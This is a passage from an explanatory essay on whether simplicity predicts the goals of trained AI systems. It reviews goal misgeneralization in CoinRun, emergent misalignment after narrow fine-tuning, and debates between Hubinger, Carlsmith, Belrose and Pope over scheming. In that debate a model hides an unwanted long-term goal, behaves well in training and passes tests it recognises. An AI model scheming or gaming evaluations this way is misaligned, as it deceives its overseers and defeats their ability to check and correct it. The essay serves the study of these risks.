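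In the comfort and privacy example, suppose an overfitted goal includes both but also weights polished floors as heavily as comfort, although the person doesn't care about floors. Polishing draws on the same budget, and the floors can't become less polished than they are today. The robot then settles at about 0.67 units of comfort, 0.67 of polish and −1.33 of privacy. True utility is −0.08, so the person loses the 2 points that a correct goal would have gained. Optimising harder doesn't make this any worse because the goal still includes privacy, whereas a robot whose goal omits privacy would keep giving it up.

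A mistaken clause can do more harm than this if it has a very large weight, so longer goals aren't always safer. But dropping a clause in this example takes a lot of confidence. Suppose the observer is unsure whether the person cares about privacy at all. If they don't, ten units of comfort are worth 4 points more than one unit. If they do, ten units are worth 2,040 points less. Leaving privacy out and choosing ten units has the higher expected value only if the odds against privacy mattering are above about 511 to 1. Under a prior that halves with each bit, a privacy clause of a little over nine bits produces those odds without any evidence about the person. At 20 units of comfort, the required odds are about 524,000 to 1, or 19 bits. Each further unit doubles the required odds, while the length of the clause stays the same.

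## Whether trained neural networks acquire simple goals

Simplicity could be evidence about a trained network's goal, because engineers train the network by searching through parameter settings, and the search may tend to end at simple solutions. If it does, and if redness is simpler than sweetness for a network that sees through a camera, then redness is a good guess for the goal of the picking robot from the first section, even though the engineers scored the robot on sweetness.

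There is good evidence that training favours simple functions, meaning simple rules for turning inputs into outputs. There is much less evidence about goals.

### Random networks and simple functions

A network computes something even before training, when its parameters are random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, examined small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a single yes or no. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists are possible. They drew 100 million random settings of the parameters and counted how often each list came up. Simple lists came up far more often than complex ones, in line with a bound from earlier work:

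P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that a random network computes the function f, and ≲ means "roughly at most". K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, based on how much a standard file-compression method shortens the list. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit on P(f).

Even so, a typical random network doesn't necessarily compute something simple, because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which cancels the halving of each function's probability. Mingard and colleagues found that their standard network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, whereas a list of outputs picked at random would almost always be close to the maximum complexity.

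Carlsmith suspects that the theorem behind this kind of bound may hold only in a trivial sense, where "simple" just means "probable". The measurements are more informative because the compression method does not depend on neural networks.

Training could in principle undo the bias. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The networks did much better when the target was simple. Bayes' rule gives each function that fits perfectly a probability proportional to P(f), and this calculation closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found.

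Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias toward simple functions by increasing the spread of the random starting parameters from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but that was no longer enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. In one comparison of 10,000 samples from each network, the strongly biased network produced only functions with a complexity of about 70 or less, and the weakly biased one produced only functions at or above that level. The weakly biased networks made many more mistakes on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. The same change made larger networks worse at classifying handwritten digits and small photographs, although the researchers couldn't calculate the probabilities for networks of that size.

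The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. So if engineers want something complicated and the data also fit a simpler rule, the simpler rule is the better guess about what the network has learned. This bias also makes the network more likely to learn something other than what the engineers wanted.

### When more data leads to a more complex rule

Whether a simpler rule survives depends partly on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it followed the minimum description length rule. Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe and wastes D bits per example compared with the best possible predictions. On N examples it costs L + ND bits more than those predictions would if they were free to describe. With little data, the description dominates and the simple rule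 is cheaper. A complex rule of length L₂ takes over from a simple one of length L₁ once N exceeds

(L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Describing redness in terms of pixels took 40 bits, and describing sweetness took 500. If a few red apples in the training orchard had been sour, so that steering by colour required an extra 0.1 bits per apple, sweetness would have given the shorter total description after 4,600 apples. If every red apple was sweet, D₁ and D₂ are equal, and redness gives the shorter total description however much data there is.

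Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into low and high numbers. Each digit's colour tended to match the right answer. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. In other experiments, a small pattern at the edge of the image was the best predictor of the answer, but only for a network that had memorised many such patterns. These networks relied most on shape when they had a moderate amount of data. With more data they switched to the patterns, which would be useless on images from elsewhere. More data can therefore move a network towards the rule its engineers want or away from it.

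The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than all at once. To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra bits lost to mistakes before the network learned that feature. On this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. This is simplicity for the network, which is the relevant kind, but the result may be more informative about how fast networks learn a feature than about how long its description would be in any language a person would write.

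### The coin at the end of the level

A network that sorts digits by colour doesn't have a goal in any interesting sense. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test on a network with something closer to one. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent earned 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

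This might not be clear from its success rate alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but a program that just cycled between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way.

The agent could also have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Training on a single reward had therefore produced one part that acted as if the goal was to go right and another that gave high value to being at the wall. Since the true goal of a machine is whatever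 drives its choices, "go right" is the better answer, but an observer who had looked only at the critic would have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

Simplicity is a plausible explanation, since "go right" barely depends on the image and "get the coin" requires finding a small object in it. But Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the length of either rule, and they mention that a substitute goal can also be easier to learn because the agent achieves it more often. In one of their experiments, an agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained it in mazes where keys were scarce, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys isn't obviously a shorter goal to describe than opening chests.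 The agent may have learned it because it came across keys sooner and more often.

In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A person would have had trouble predicting this, because "yellow" and "diagonal line" are both descriptions that seem short to a person. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on whether AI systems will come to deceive their trainers, explains a preference for colour over shape by asking which is simpler for training to build. A commenter replied that the data may matter more, arguing that image classifiers rely on texture because engineers train them on small random crops that rarely show a whole object, and that they learn shapes when the crops are larger. Hubinger answered that the data and the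 training process's bias are both essential.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. A little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in one corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. Marty and colleagues' account would predict this delay, since training can keep favouring a simple rule that is slightly wrong over a complex one that is right.

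### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models offer a test with much richer concepts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write code with security flaws, it also began to express harmful views on unrelated topics. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is surprising because the model could have fit the training examples with a much narrower change in behaviour.

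Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning produces the broad change rather than a narrow one. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. To get one, they had to penalize the model whenever its answers outside medicine diverged from the original model's. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions.

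They compared broad and narrow solutions in three sizes, from a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activity to a much larger set of adjustments. They scaled each solution's adjustments up and down and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training examples. The broad solutions reached a lower loss than the narrow ones, even when each was at its best scale, and usually with a smaller norm (the square root of the sum of the squared adjustments). The broad solutions were also more stable. When the researchers added random noise to the adjustments, the narrow solution's loss rose faster at every level of noise. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became broadly misaligned.

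A model that misbehaves everywhere fits purely medical examples better than one built for medicine, possibly because the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose the broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 90%, while the narrow one gives it 95% on the 97% of questions it recognises and 1% on the rest. The narrow model has the higher average probability, at about 92%, but it also has the higher loss, at 0.19 compared with 0.11. This is because the loss is the average of −ln(probability), which heavily penalises confident mistakes. It is uncertain whether models fail to recognise medical questions this often, since they are usually good at identifying what a text is about.

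Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions in another way. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size changed during training. No run reached a similar or lower loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects, and in most of their experiments misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. These results partly support the view that the broad solution is easier, but they tried only one kind of variation and did not use a penalty.

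*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives reasons for doubt. The study fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had already learned 93% of the task at the last checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) where they were still no more misaligned than their secure counterparts. If general misbehaviour were always the simplest way to fit the data, we would expect it to appear first, because simple rules have their greatest advantage when data are scarce. Each model saw every example only once, so it had seen little data early in training.

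With medical advice, however, the results were much closer to Soligo and colleagues'. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90% of what it had learned. This may be partly because the test's questions about people's safety overlap with reckless medical advice. But the contrast suggests that whether broad misbehaviour is the easy solution depends on the model and on how close the examples are to a concept it already has.

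### From a small change to a goal

The experiments measured norms rather than description lengths, so they do not show that training follows Occam's razor by preferring "be harmful" to the longer instruction "be harmful when the subject is medicine". A change with a small norm can still need a long description. For example, changing each of a million parameters by a random amount of about 0.01 gives a norm of only 10 but takes millions of bits to write down, while changing one parameter by 1,000 gives a norm of 1,000 and can be described in one line. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that training a network to keep all its parameters small favours short programs. Even if that is right, Soligo and colleagues measured only the adjustments to a model that already contained a great deal of knowledge. The closest counterpart is conditional description length given the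 original model, which they did not measure.

The broad solution also fitted the training examples better, so we can't tell how much of its success came from simplicity.

A more basic difficulty is that a tendency to give harmful answers isn't yet a goal. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote "end the friendship", and after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun. But completing a sentence doesn't require the model to choose means to an end. The CoinRun agent gave better evidence of a goal, because it found its way past new obstacles to the same place. Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices in a small grid world. It gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for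 the target's old position was still goal-directed. A comparable test for a language model would check whether it works around obstacles to do harm.

Other findings fit poorly with a single new goal. Zhang and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score can range from 73 to 99 depending on the question, and that its internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will score badly. They also fine-tuned models on real answers from an online chemistry forum. The most up-voted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model a harmful goal. Perhaps further training of almost any kind weakens the effect of the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned worsened the most, which would fit that explanation.

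### The argument for hidden goals

In these experiments, the change was visible in the model's behaviour. Some researchers worry that training could also produce a scheming system, one that has a goal its trainers wouldn't want and behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. Such a system would behave the same way in training as a well-intentioned one, so it matters which of the two is simpler.

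Hubinger compares three systems that all behave perfectly in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has an instruction to find out and do what its trainers want. The third, a schemer, has some other long-term goal, such as getting as many gold coins as possible, and works out that it should please its trainers for now. All three need to understand the world and plan equally well, so Hubinger assumes that their descriptions differ in length only in the part that specifies the goal. In the first system, this part grows with the complexity of what the trainers want. In the schemer, it can be the shortest long-term goal there is, because any long-term goal gives the system a reason to behave well in training. If what the trainers want is complicated enough, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

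The schemer does have to reason more each time it acts, which counts against it if training penalises running time. Hubinger doubts such a penalty will help much. In translation experiments, networks barely large enough to fit their training data did worst on new examples, so engineers have a reason to use larger networks, which have computing power to spare.

Robert Kirk, a commenter on the talk, objected that a schemer can please its trainers only if its model of the world already represents what they want. A well-intentioned system's goal could then be a pointer to that representation, and this pointer need not be longer than a pointer to gold coins. Hubinger left the size of the difference open. If schemers had a ten-bit advantage, he thought a modest change to training might offset it, but a 10,000-bit advantage would require very different training.

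Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. We can point to each concept with its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average, though an inefficient code or an unusually obscure goal could take more. If pointing to the simplest goal of a well-behaved system takes about the average number of bits, and each bit takes up one parameter, then even a schemer whose goal needed no pointer would save at most 50 parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters, that is one parameter in 20 billion. Carlsmith also points out that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, which could cancel the saving.

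Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how sensitive training is to length. If simpler goals are more likely because they free parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion should hardly matter. But if the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured applied to goals with a = 1, a goal that was 50 bits shorter would be about a million billion times as probable. Nobody has measured such a bias for goals. The argument for scheming requires training to be extremely sensitive to small differences in length, and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't rule that out.

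Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that training selects strictly for simple goals. If it did, it should produce the simplest long-term goal, even one unrelated to the training. If "maximise hydrogen" had the shortest description, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. But people who worry about scheming usually imagine a goal related to the training, perhaps something to do with gold. One could reply that concepts used often in training become easier to point to. However, the intended goal is among those concepts, so it would become simpler too.

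The usual explanation for why simple functions succeed also applies less well to goals. A network that favours simple patterns predicts well because many patterns in the world are simple. A goal doesn't describe a pattern in the world, so a simple goal isn't more accurate than a complicated one.

### A parody with overfitting

Another argument for scheming relies on the number of possible goals rather than the length of their descriptions. Many long-term goals would lead a system to scheme and few goals would make it behave well for the right reasons, so a schemer seems more likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parody. There are vastly more ways for a network to memorise its training examples than to learn the real pattern, because a network that memorises can do anything on new examples, while one that has learned the pattern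 can do only one thing. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce networks that fail on new examples.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the functions that fit the training data is no guide to which one training produces. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. It got new sums right, even though nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong almost everywhere else. Networks are able to learn functions that fail this way. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

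They respond to the argument from simplicity in the same way. By that argument, a network that memorises the training problems should be simpler than one that adds correctly, because it could do something very simple on all new inputs, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith replied in the discussion of their post that the memorising network is not simpler. A rule that adds correctly on 992 problems and then switches to a constant answer needs a way to tell those problems from the rest, which makes it longer than plain addition. His reply seems right, and Mingard and colleagues' results support it.

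Carlsmith also defended a modest use of counting with an example. Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, hardly changes that. Similarly, the fact that networks don't just memorise would count against scheming only if memorising and scheming shared some property that training disfavours. Belrose and Pope suggest sensitivity to the input as one candidate, since networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply once it sees an opportunity.

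Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things, and that we should count programs, including all the ways of filling in the parts that a program doesn't use. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits. If it takes 3 bits to specify addition and the other 7 do nothing, 128 strings add correctly. If it takes 6 bits to specify memorising and the other 4 determine the answers to new problems, only 16 strings memorise. By this count, the general rule is more common than memorising. Mingard and colleagues similarly counted settings of the parameters, many of which compute the same function.

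Hubinger argued that this way of counting can still favour scheming. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe. Describing a model as having some long-term goal takes 20 bits, and specifying which goal takes another 15. Each particular long-term goal then takes 35 bits and is 1/32 as probable as the intended one. But there are 2¹⁵ of them, so together they are 1,024 times as probable as the intended goal.

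Belrose answered that weighting programs by length is already a substantial assumption, and that nothing shows it holds for neural networks. Another participant noted that the calculation leaves out goals that are neither long-term nor exactly what the trainers wanted. "Go right" was such a goal in CoinRun, and there may be many like it. In the example with invented numbers, the intended goal is the shortest, so an observer who chose the shortest goal that fits would declare the system safe when the odds were about a thousand to one that it was not.

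### Simplicity as a clue to a network's goal

Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have a separate part that stores a goal. They think a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people describe these as a goal when convenient. Even a system with an explicit goal may not act as the goal's short description suggests. Their example is a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. "Minimise the risk of lawsuits" describes the second program in a few words. But as the system compares more plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick ones that exploit flaws in the rating program, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. Carlsmith objects that explicit goals sometimes explain behaviour well. For example, someone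 who buys a ticket to New York usually does so because they want to go there.

When a network does pursue a goal consistently, simplicity can help an engineer guess the goal, provided the engineer measures simplicity for that network. For the picking robot, the engineer could use Marty and colleagues' method to train fresh copies on two artificial orchards, one where only colour predicts the score and one where only the subtler signs of sweetness do. If copies learn the colour rule from 300 apples but need 20,000 to learn the sweetness rule, redness is the better guess for a robot trained where redness and sweetness always went together.

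The guess is weaker for a large language model, which may be able to use almost any concept as a goal with little added complexity. Simplicity is still a reason to doubt contrived goals, but it hardly helps us choose between "do what the user would endorse" and "do what the user will rate highly".

The engineer can test the guess in either case by giving the robot a choice between a sour red apple and a sweet green one, or by giving the language model a task where the highest-rated answer is not the one the user would endorse. But a schemer that recognised the test would pass it. The engineer would then have only the theoretical arguments about length, unless they could find the goal by looking inside the network.
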